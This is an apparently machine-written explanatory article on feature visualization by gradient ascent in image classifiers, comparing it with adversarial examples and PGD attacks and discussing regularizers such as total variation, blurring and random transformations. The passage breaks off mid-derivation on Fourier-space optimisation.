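# Feature visualization by gradient ascent: natural behaviour or adversarial structure?

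## What a feature visualization is and what it is meant to show

Feature visualization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks, mostly those that classify images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network, starts from an image of random noise, and repeatedly adjusts the image until that part responds strongly. The result is often a strange picture, with rows of eyes, swirls of fur or fragments of wheels, and researchers read it as evidence of what the chosen part detects. But almost the same procedure produces adversarial examples, which are images that make a network give absurd answers. The picture may therefore show what the network responds to in ordinary photographs, or it may produce a strong response only because of a quirk in the network's arithmetic.

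### Images, units and gradients

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so an image 224 pixels high and 224 wide has 150,528. The network processes the list in layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous set. Most of this research concerns convolutional networks, in which a single neuron multiplies the values in a small window of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the products, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Neurons that share the same weights and differ only in the position of their window form a channel, which amounts to one detector applied at every position in the image. The last layer outputs a score for each possible class, such as "school bus" or "bell pepper".

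A *unit* is any single number inside the network that a researcher can try to increase, and its value for a given image is its *activation*. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), whose method later critics used as their test case, describes several options. A researcher can choose a neuron at one position or a whole channel across all positions, as in most of the article's pictures. A researcher can also choose a class and increase either its raw score or its probability. The network converts the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one, so the easiest way to raise one probability is often to make the other classes unlikely. The article reports that increasing raw scores gave better pictures.

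A unit can also be a *direction*, a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than single neurons. Much recent work uses more carefully chosen directions. For instance, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies the vision model DINOv3 using a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break a layer's activations into components that ideally each represent one concept.

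The gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels is a list of rates, one for each of the 150,528 numbers in the image. Each rate is how fast the activation changes when that number is raised slightly and the others stay fixed. For an active neuron in the first layer, the gradient is just the neuron's own weights. For a unit deep in the network, it depends on the whole image, but a computer can still calculate it in a single backward pass through the layers. The researcher uses the gradient to find which way to nudge every pixel at once so that the activation rises.

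Feature visualization puts this to use. With the network's weights frozen, and with *a*(*x*) for the unit's activation on an image *x*, the aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x),$$

the image on which the activation is highest. In practice the computer takes many small steps along the gradient and stops at an image with a high activation, which need not be the highest possible. Researchers also call the method activation maximisation.

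### Visualizations, dataset examples and adversarial examples

An example from *Feature Visualization* shows what these images look like and how easily they can be misread. It concerns channel 143 of mixed4a, a middle layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. Plain optimisation produced a picture with two eyes and downward-curving edges, which might suggest that the channel responds to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images together, rewarding differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. They all still showed fur, so the revised guess was that the channel responds to fur texture.

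To check it, they looked at *dataset examples*, real images chosen from a dataset for the activation they give the unit. These were broadly consistent with the second guess. One was a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the channel.

Many researchers look only at dataset examples, which is simpler, but real photographs contain many things at once. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that if a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, one cannot tell whether the bird or the branch is responsible. The dataset may also lack the image that would settle the question. An optimised image starts from noise, so any structure in it appeared because it raised the activation or because of a constraint the researcher imposed. However, a dataset includes examples of weak and moderate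 responses as well as strong ones, while optimisation usually gives one extreme case.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, by optimisation, so that the network makes a mistake a person would not. The best-known one involves the same GoogLeNet. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels of a panda photograph, and shifted each value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the error. That is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The network had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures. The two images look the same to a person. Researchers have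 tried for more than a decade to remove this weakness, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a gradient ascent that began from noise and raised the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, an older classifier, with no constraint on the image. The result was fine-grained noise that the network classified as a bell pepper, though no person would. They call such pictures "rubbish" or "fooling" examples. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert call them adversarial examples, although they are not made by altering a photograph. Published visualizations look better than this because researchers add a *regularizer*, a penalty or other device that steers the optimisation away from noise. The pictures that people find convincing are therefore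 partly a product of choices about what a picture should look like, which is why many of the suspicions about them arise.

### What researchers do with the pictures

The first use is to guess what a unit detects. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that certain channels in an early layer of InceptionV1 detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each channel at its own orientation. The first of their seven arguments uses feature visualization. Optimising an image for one of these units reliably produces curves, which they take to establish a causal link rather than just a correlation. The other six arguments draw on photographs, artificial curves, and the weights into and out of the units. *Curve Detectors*, a longer study of the same units, separates the claims contained in the phrase "this unit detects curves". It is easy to show that a strong response reliably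 means a curve is present. The claims that the curve itself causes the response, and that the unit responds to curves of many kinds, are more contentious.

The second use is to explain larger parts of the network, called circuits. Once researchers have a guess for what each unit detects, they try to read the weights that connect the units. A weight on its own shows only that one numbered channel excites or inhibits another. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where one has to invent names for the stored values before the instructions make sense. It describes feature visualizations as "essentially automatic variable names for neurons". With these names, researchers can see that window units excite a car-detecting unit in InceptionV1 from the upper part of its field and wheel units excite it from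 the lower part, which matches the layout of a car.

The explanation is only as good as the names, however. If the picture for the "wheel" unit misleads, the account of the car unit is wrong too, and so is anything built on top of that. Some units resist naming altogether. Channel 55 of the layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues note that if two units with five meanings each are connected, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. (One proposed reason for such mixtures is superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions.)

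Feature visualization also has more practical uses. Nguyen and colleagues describe a bug that scrambles the colour channels of every image before it reaches a classifier. The bug might not show up in accuracy figures, but visualizations of a network trained on the scrambled images had the scrambled colours. They also synthesised images to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. To test this on a real photograph, they erased the bird from one, and the network still reported a bird. This is about the best one can ask of the method, since an odd synthetic image led to a correct prediction about natural data. More recently, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) visualizes the neurons that contributed to a particular decision and uses the optimised images as a step towards explaining it in words.

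### Three senses of the question

The people who developed the method acknowledged in *Feature Visualization* that by itself it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" of a network. A more serious doubt is whether the images show what the network responds to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ask what would follow if people could not perceive the features that a network is truly sensitive to, as adversarial examples might suggest. The appealing images would then reflect the regularizer more than the unit.

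Geometry gives one reason to take the doubt seriously. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that a standard classifier of small photographs assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They estimated that these images vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class vary along about 10. Gradient ascent that can stop anywhere in so large a set is unlikely to stop at an image a person would recognise.

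A high activation also does not show that the model treats the optimised image as a natural example of the feature. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts human brain activity. The optimised image drove the model's predicted response in a face-selective brain area about four times as high as a portrait photograph did. The paper interprets this to mean that the optimiser found an image that pushes the model's face-related directions harder than photographs can, and cautions that this does not make the image a face for the model in any everyday sense.

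The question of whether a visualization reflects natural behaviour or adversarial structure has at least three meanings, and people who disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions.

One is *resemblance*, or whether the image contains patterns that occur in natural data, meaning inputs like those the network was trained and tested on. Zhou and colleagues require an explanation to be close to natural images and to activate the unit strongly. These two requirements often conflict. Favouring activation too much makes the image noisy, while favouring realism too much produces a generic photograph that shows nothing about the unit.

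Another is *prediction*, meaning that someone who has seen the visualization can tell which natural inputs will activate the unit. Borowski and colleagues tested this by showing people the visualizations for a unit and then asking them to choose which of two photographs activates it more. For this purpose the image has to be informative, but it doesn't have to be realistic. For example, the visualization of the dog-head unit in *Zoom In* has impossible geometry but still gives a good idea of what the unit responds to.

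The third sense is *shared processing*, which concerns how activation reaches the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, argue that a good visualization of a "cat" unit should activate much the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. If it activates the "cat" unit through different intermediate units, it does not explain how the network processes cats, however catlike it looks.

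A visualization can meet one of the three criteria, resemblance, prediction and shared processing, without meeting the others. Suppose a unit fires on most photographs of dogs because it responds to shaggy fur. One visualization method produces a convincing picture of a sheepdog. The picture closely resembles natural data, but a viewer who takes it to mean "dog" will wrongly expect the unit to fire on a greyhound and not on a sheepskin rug. Another method produces a lattice of violet curls that appears in no photograph. A viewer who guesses "something shaggy" will correctly predict that the unit fires on the rug and not on the greyhound, even though the image does not resemble natural data. Either image could still fail on shared processing if it excites the unit through earlier units that respond to fine checkerboards but not to any photograph of a dog. Neither inspecting the image nor testing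 the viewer's predictions would reveal this failure.

A pattern can be both "adversarial" and "natural", since the first term concerns whether a network errs where a person would not, and the second concerns whether the pattern occurs in ordinary data. A pattern too faint for people to notice could run through ordinary photographs and help the network label them correctly, and an optimiser could alter that same pattern to make the network err. The literature calls such patterns non-robust features.

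## Running the ascent, and how it matches an adversarial attack

A researcher making a feature visualization and an attacker making an adversarial example run almost the same program. The main differences are the starting image and how much they let it change.

### The procedure

The researcher first picks an objective *a*(*x*), the number to be increased, and a starting image *x*. The computer then repeats one update:

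$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \nabla a(x).$$

Here ∇*a*(*x*) is the gradient, one rate for each pixel value, and *η* is the step size, a small positive number. In each round the computer recalculates the gradient and adds *η* times the result to the current image, so the pixel values that affect the activation most change the most. If the step is short enough for the gradient to stay roughly constant along it, the activation rises by about *η* times the sum of the squared rates, which is never negative. Training a network uses the same calculation but changes the weights and keeps the images fixed.

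Researchers have started the ascent from different images. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in a technical report, *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, and drew each starting pixel at random between 0 and 1. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from all zeros, which represented the average training photograph in their network, and added the average back at the end. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from the average photograph plus faint noise, about one brightness level in 255. Different draws of that noise led to different final images.

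Researchers find the step size by trial and error, as there is no formula for it. Erhan and colleagues reported that a single step size worked for every unit in a layer. They stopped the ascent when the activation no longer rose by much, while others stop at a target activation or after a fixed number of steps. A deep unit's activation can have many separate peaks, and the ascent climbs only the one it is on.

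If a neuron outputs zero on the starting image, its gradient may also be zero, in which case the ascent never begins. Erhan and colleagues avoided this by maximising the weighted sum going into the neuron, before the nonlinearity. The basic method is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise and uses gradient ascent to increase the activation of a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, with added penalties to keep the image smooth.

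### Choosing what to maximise

A single neuron's activation depends only on the pixels in one patch of the image, so its picture forms there. For a channel, the computer adds up the activations at all positions, and the pattern tends to repeat across the image. *Feature Visualization* also lists an objective for an entire layer, the sum of its squared activations, which amplifies whatever the layer already responds to.

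Directions need a little more care. *Probing the Probes* (2025) studies directions that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse", and maximises

$$\frac{f(x) \cdot v}{\lVert f(x) \rVert},$$

where *f*(*x*) is the layer's list of activations and *v* is the direction. Without the division, an image could do well by making every activation larger, whether or not they lined up with *v*. The paper notes that plain ascent on this objective still often produces fine-grained artifacts like those in adversarial examples.

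For an output class, the choice is between the raw score *S* and the probability *P* that the network computes from all the scores with a function called softmax:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}.$$

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives "bell pepper" a score of 5 and every other class a score of 0. The probability of "bell pepper" is then about 13%. Raising its score to 10 increases the probability to about 96%. Lowering the other 999 scores to −5 has the same effect, because the probability depends only on the differences between scores, but the evidence for a pepper is then no stronger than before.

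The gradient has the same property. Following the logarithm of the probability means following

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k,$$

which is the direction that raises the chosen score minus an average of the directions that raise all the scores, weighted by their current probabilities. When a rival class is in the lead, much of each step goes into suppressing it.

Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for using raw scores. They also tried probabilities, and the results were "not visually prominent". *Feature Visualization* mentions another possible reason, that softmax may be harder to optimise through. But it also reports trying a mathematically equivalent objective that is usually easier to optimise, and the pictures didn't seem any better. That counts somewhat against the second explanation, though the comparison was informal.

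Raw scores have a drawback too. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimised for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" as well, perhaps even more, since the two antelopes look alike. Maximising the probability would favour features that set the hartebeest apart. A raw score therefore suits a researcher who wants to know what counts as evidence for a class. A probability is better for finding what distinguishes the class from the others, which is usually what matters to an attacker, since any change in the ranking of the classes will do.

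### The same loop as an attack

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the main tool for testing robustness. Its update is

$$x \leftarrow \Pi\left(x + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))\right).$$

*L* is the loss, the number that training reduces, and it is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The sign function replaces each rate by +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, the step size *α*. The projection Π then takes any value that differs from the original photograph by more than a limit *ε* and moves it back to that limit. Despite its name, the method is an ascent, because going down the negative of the loss means going up the loss itself.

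| | Feature visualization | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Activation of a neuron, channel, direction or class score | Loss on the correct label, or the score or probability of a chosen wrong class |
| Starting point | Noise, a blank image or an average image | A photograph, or a random point very close to it |
| Update | A step along the gradient | A step along the sign of the gradient, then the projection |
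| Limit on the change | None in the plain method; a regularizer in most published work | No pixel value may end up more than *ε* from the photograph |
| Success criterion | A high activation and a picture that tells a person something | The network's label changes and a person's would not |

The sign function matters less than it appears to, because it reflects how the change to the image is limited. Stepping along the signs of the gradient raises the objective fastest when each pixel's change is limited separately, while stepping along the gradient itself is fastest when the total squared change is limited.

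*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the same ascent to make adversarial examples and visualizations, without taking the sign of the gradient. The adversarial ascent starts from a photograph and climbs the raw score of a wrong class for 30 steps. After each step, the image is projected back to within a set limit of the photograph, and a small penalty keeps the change smooth. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.01 was enough to make a convolutional network classify a ladybug as a monarch butterfly. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, needed a limit of 0.05. The visualization ascent climbs the same kind of score for 1,000 steps, but it starts from noise and doesn't have to stay close to a photograph.

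Attackers typically take more steps than they need to reach the limit on how much each pixel can change. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 steps of size *ε*/4 from each of five starting points. A pixel that always moved in the same direction would reach the limit after four steps, so the remaining steps are for adjusting the direction of each pixel's change.

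Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses for each image fell in a narrow range. Yet in similar experiments the changes to the image were nearly at right angles to one another, about as different as random patterns would be. Many unrelated patterns can therefore fool a network about equally well, even within a tiny distance of one photograph. A search that starts from noise has far more room to move. If it behaves similarly, a very high activation is weak evidence that the image is the only pattern, or the most typical one, that the unit responds to.

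### Why such small changes are enough

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the power of these attacks with a unit that only multiplies and adds. Suppose such a unit multiplies each of the 150,528 values in a colour image by a weight and sums the results. Some of the weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01, and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Now move each value by 1/255, a single brightness level, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each value adds 0.01/255 to the activation, which is about 0.00004. All the contributions have the same sign, so the total is

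$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

If a coin toss decides the direction for each pixel instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of a sum of *n* random contributions grows only as the square root of *n*, so the activation typically moves by about

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 0.015.$$

The two changes would be equally hard to see, but one has about 388 (√150,528) times the effect of the random noise. To match it, the noise would have to shift every pixel by 388 brightness levels, which is more than the maximum possible shift of 255.

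The 5.9 change should be compared with the unit's response to photographs. If the values in a photograph vary by about 0.25 around their average and are unrelated to the weights, they typically move the activation by about 1. The invisible change then moves the activation about six times as much as everything visible in the photograph. A photograph that lines up with the weights would produce a much higher activation, and for a useful detector, some photographs do line up this way.

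A search without constraints can go much further. Starting from uniform grey, it can push each pixel to black or white according to the sign of its weight, which raises the activation by about 753. If the weights form no visible pattern, the result looks like static. The steepest route leads straight there, without having to pass through anything like a photograph. If nothing keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1, the activation has no maximum, because doubling the pattern doubles its effect. Erhan and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the pixel values after every step so that the image's overall magnitude matched that of the average training image. For a linear unit, the image of a fixed magnitude that produces the highest activation is a picture of the weights.

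In this example the visualization and the attack are the same pattern. The attacker adds a faint copy of the weights' signs to a photograph, and the researcher displays a full-contrast copy by itself. The picture is also accurate, since it shows exactly how each pixel affects the activation. In a real case, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a single weighted sum to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 according to the signs of the weights raised the error rate to 99%. The sign pattern accurately represents the unit, but they remark that a person would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

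The square-root factor also applies beyond this toy example. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that it holds for any classifier whose boundaries between classes are flat enough. To change the label of an image with *d* pixel values, random noise must be about √*d* times as large as the smallest adversarial change that would do so. If an attacker may use only a random 1% of the possible directions, the smallest change that works is only about ten times as large as it would be without the restriction. Restricting the search at random is therefore a poor defence against such patterns.

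The example is less general in keeping the weights at 0.01 however large the image is, which makes the effect of the attack grow in proportion to the number of pixels. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard networks before training, the effect of a gradient-sign step of fixed size grows more slowly, as the square root of the number of pixels.

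### Where the linear picture stops holding

For small changes to the image, many deep networks behave like a single weighted sum of the pixels. Their raw scores are exact weighted sums as long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive value. When a neuron does switch, the weights change, and the old gradient is out of date.

The distance at which this starts to matter varies. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that class scores follow the straight-line prediction very closely for small adversarial changes. Goodfellow and colleagues traced a digit classifier's scores much further along the sign of the gradient and found long straight stretches joined at bends, with the same wrong labels persisting across a wide range.

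The approximation seems to be worst in the direction the optimiser takes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) measured its error on small photographs, with no pixel value moving by more than 8/255. The error was much larger for changes along the gradient's signs than for random changes. It also depended strongly on the total size of the change, even when the limit per pixel stayed the same. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) reports that ordinary networks are considerably less linear around their data than networks trained on adversarial examples. As Mądry and colleagues allowed larger changes, the successful ones aligned less and less with the gradient at the original photograph, and some even pointed against it.

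A visualization changes the image much more than any of these attacks, often over hundreds of steps, and the gradient changes along the way. The linear argument explains why meaningless patterns raise an activation so easily at the start, but we can't use it to predict the final image. According to *Feature Visualization*, a long enough run without constraints tends to show some of what the neuron really detects, but noise dominates the image. So natural and adversarial parts can appear in the same picture, and we can't tell them apart by how high the activation is.

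### From Erhan to fooling images

Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009, before adversarial examples had a name. Researchers could already display a network's first-layer weights as pictures, and they wanted something similar for deeper layers. The networks were small and trained without labels on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural image patches of 12 by 12. Maximising the activation of third-layer units produced shapes like incomplete digits, and some of the units trained on patches seemed to detect corners.

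Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's image to the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for. This was a sensible check, but it only shows that an image is specific to a unit, and an adversarial pattern could be too. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starts already led to different patterns. They doubted that a simple picture of a deep unit would exist for much larger images, though they hoped that convolutional networks might help.

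In December 2013 two papers applied optimisation of this kind to large image classifiers, with very different results. Simonyan and colleagues used a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They maximised a class score minus a penalty on the squared pixel values,

$$S_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2,$$

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The images were ghostly and crowded, but people could make out parts of the right objects, such as dog faces and cup handles.

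The other paper had Erhan among its authors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from a photograph and looked for the smallest change *r* that would give it a chosen wrong label:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert \quad \text{so that } x + r \text{ gets the label } l,$$

with all pixel values staying between 0 and 1. They couldn't solve this exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label. AlexNet, the best-known classifier of the time, labelled a whole series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two brightness levels. They named these images adversarial examples.

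Their digit experiments show that chosen changes to the input affect a trained network far more than random ones. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still got 51% of them right. The paper also argued that the study of single units, including Erhan's earlier work, had "relatively little utility beyond confirming certain intuitions".

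Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets, scattered so finely that there is one near almost every photograph. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues offered the linear account and concluded instead that the examples fill broad, continuous regions, which can be reached by moving in roughly the right direction. If so, an ascent doesn't need luck to find them. Goodfellow's team tested this on images of pure noise, using a network trained on small photographs. On average, a single gradient step toward a chosen class gave that class a probability of at least 50% in 75% of attempts. The success rate was 100% for "frog" and 25% for "airplane", the hardest class.

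In the same month, Nguyen and colleagues showed that networks could be highly confident about images that people found meaningless. Most of their experiments used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm randomly changed a population of images and, for each class, kept the image the network had given the highest probability so far. For a digit classifier, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence.

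ImageNet classes were harder. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99% or more. The median rose to 88.11% when the algorithm instead evolved small formulas that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tend to draw regular shapes and repeated motifs. The same network's median confidence on real validation photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it classified correctly.

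They then repeated the ascent of Simonyan and colleagues, but maximised the class probability and left out the penalty. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable, yet confidence reached 99.99%. Restoring the penalty made the images easier to recognise, and average confidence was still 98.6%. Confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether a person will recognise anything in an image.

These "fooling images" share features with both visualizations and adversarial examples. They start from noise or a nearly blank image and aren't tied to a particular photograph, as with a visualization, but they count as a success when the network is confident of something that a person would deny, as with an adversarial example. Nguyen and colleagues explain the difference between fooling images and adversarial examples by where each lies in the space of possible images. A classifier divides that whole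 space among its classes, so each class gets far more territory than its photographs occupy. An adversarial example sits just across a border from a real photograph, while a fooling image can lie deep inside a class's territory and far from any photograph.

Some of the images, however, had recognizable features of their class. The "baseball" image had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" image had orange against blue. A second network with the same design, trained from a different random start, gave the same top label to about 64% of the ImageNet fooling images made with regular shapes. That is far above chance for 1,000 classes, so the search had often found something that both networks had learned from the data. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the search only needs to find features that distinguish a class, not assemble them into a whole object.

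Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the elegant geometric patterns must come from the preferences built into the search. They reasoned that because one gradient step from noise could also fool a network, the patterns could not be especially good at fooling it.

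## Constraining the image with hand-made rules

Unconstrained ascent produces images dominated by noise, even when the step size is tuned. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe the noise as a way of activating units that does not occur in real life, and think it is closely related to adversarial examples. They do not claim to understand fully why it forms.

Researchers have tried many ways to keep the noise out, which the article arranges on a spectrum from no constraint to picking only dataset examples. The methods in between are, from weaker to stronger, penalties on fine detail, random shifts and rotations that the pattern has to withstand, and learned priors, which are models of natural images trained on data. Stronger constraints give more realistic pictures, but they make it harder to tell which parts of a picture are there because of the unit. Penalties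 and transformations use hand-written rules and need no trained model of images.

### Why the noise forms checkerboards

Part of the noise comes from the network's architecture. Convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through the layers, often with a strided convolution, whose window moves two pixels at a time instead of one. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an image of 16 by 16 pixels and a 2-by-2 window with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. The windows don't overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore 1 for three pixels in every block of four and −1 for the fourth, whatever the image contains. If the window moved one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights, and its gradient would be 2.

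Overlapping windows can also cover pixels unevenly. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) gives the example of a window three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time. Along a row, every other pixel falls inside two windows and the rest fall inside one. In two dimensions, some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out a more extreme case in ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks. Some of their layers have a one-pixel window that moves two pixels at a time, so three-quarters of the values entering such a layer receive no gradient through it.

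Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, so the whole gradient goes to that value, which adds a less regular pattern. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found that replacing max pooling with averaging greatly reduced the fine detail in the gradients.

Both an ascent and an adversarial attack add these patterns to the image at every step. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) made 1,000 copies of a photograph with different noise in each, computed an attack for each copy and summed the attacks. Faint checkerboards appeared in the sum. Odena and colleagues guessed that concentrating the gradient on a few pixels might make adversarial examples worse, but did not test this. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* gives the guess some support. It compares networks that differ only in how they shrink the image, with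 20 of each kind. Their accuracies were very close, but the networks that used averaging were more robust to attack than those that used strides or max pooling.

Architecture can't be the whole explanation, since an ascent can end in static even for a single weighted sum of pixels. But the number of layers between the unit and the pixels seems to matter. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied feature visualization to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. A simple version of their method gave clear pictures for early layers, which they attribute to the gradient's short path.

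### Penalising fine detail

The most direct rule is to subtract a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the ascent climbs *a*(*x*) − *λ* TV(*x*). TV stands for total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2}.$$

Here *i* and *j* number the rows and columns, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In a row of 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a single edge from black to white adds 1 to the sum, while alternating black and white pixels add 223. The penalty is therefore much larger for noise than for objects with outlines.

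Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced this penalty to the field in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), which reconstructed images from a network's internal activations. They found that plain total variation left isolated spikes in the image, and removed them by raising each term of the sum to a power greater than one. With a power of two, a sudden jump from black to white still adds 1 to the penalty, but a gradual change in ten equal steps adds only 0.1. The ascent therefore spreads changes out, which blurs real edges.

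The squared penalty also does little to suppress faint noise. If neighbouring pixels in the row alternate by a single brightness level out of 255, the plain total variation penalty for the whole row is about 0.87, nearly as much as for a full edge. The squared penalty is about 0.003. Adversarial attacks use patterns this faint, so an image can look smooth and still contain them.

Blurring has a similar effect. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues give, the update becomes

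$$x \leftarrow r(x) + \eta \nabla a(x),$$

where *r* blurs the image slightly. Each round wipes out some of the fine detail, which survives only if the gradient keeps putting it back. According to *Feature Visualization*, this is equivalent to a penalty on the squared strength of each fine pattern, with finer patterns paying more. A sharp edge contains fine detail as well, so blurring removes genuine edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, preserves edges somewhat better.

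These penalties encode very little about what photographs look like. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) describes total variation as a weak but relatively unbiased prior, and finds that images reconstructed from the deep layers of AlexNet were still noisy under it. Nguyen and colleagues observe that hand-made rules match only the local statistics of photographs. An image optimised for "bell pepper" may contain several patches of shiny green skin but no whole pepper. This may be because the network never learned the overall shape, or because an optimiser that changes individual pixels can add another patch of skin more easily than it can form a whole pepper. We can't tell which explanation is right from the image alone.

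### Shifting, scaling and rotating

Another kind of rule requires the image to keep activating the unit when it moves. Before each step, the computer applies a random transformation *τ*, such as a small shift, and the ascent climbs the average activation over all of them:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[a(\tau(x))\right].$$

To see why this suppresses noise, suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels at a fixed position. Its weights form vertical stripes, and the image contains the same stripes. If the stripes alternate at every pixel, shifting the image sideways by one pixel swaps black and white, which reverses the sign of the response. The average response over all horizontal shifts of up to 16 pixels either way is then only about 3% of the unshifted response. If the stripes are smooth waves that repeat every 100 pixels, the average is about 83%.

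For a unit this simple, random shifts amount to blurring the weights. Many deeper units, however, respond to an edge anywhere within some region, so they stay active when the edge moves. The edge can therefore remain sharp in the picture, while a pattern that has to line up with particular pixels is lost. Odena and colleagues show the effect with DeepDream, which performs ascent on a whole layer's activations. Applying the network at one fixed position left severe artifacts in the image, and changing the position at every step reduced them.

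Attackers also use random transformations. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) describes optimising the surface pattern of a three-dimensional object over random viewing angles, and notes that this resembles a method Athalye and colleagues used to create adversarial examples in the real world. So a pattern can keep its effect on a network across many viewpoints and still be adversarial. Random transformations make brittle patterns harder to find, but they don't show that the remaining patterns occur in natural data.

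### Ascent in Fourier coordinates

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so broad waves are strong and fine ones are weak. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore adjust the strengths of the waves instead of the pixel values, and rescale them so that all frequencies have equal energy. They also convert the colour channels into coordinates that are uncorrelated in the training images, since red, green and blue usually rise and fall together.

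The mathematics is short. Write the image as *x* = *Az*, where *z* is the list of rescaled wave strengths and *A* turns it into pixels. The gradient with respect to *z* is *A*ᵀ∇*a*(*x*), so a step of size *η* along it changes the image by

$$\Delta x = \eta A A^{\mathsf{T}} \nabla a(x)$$

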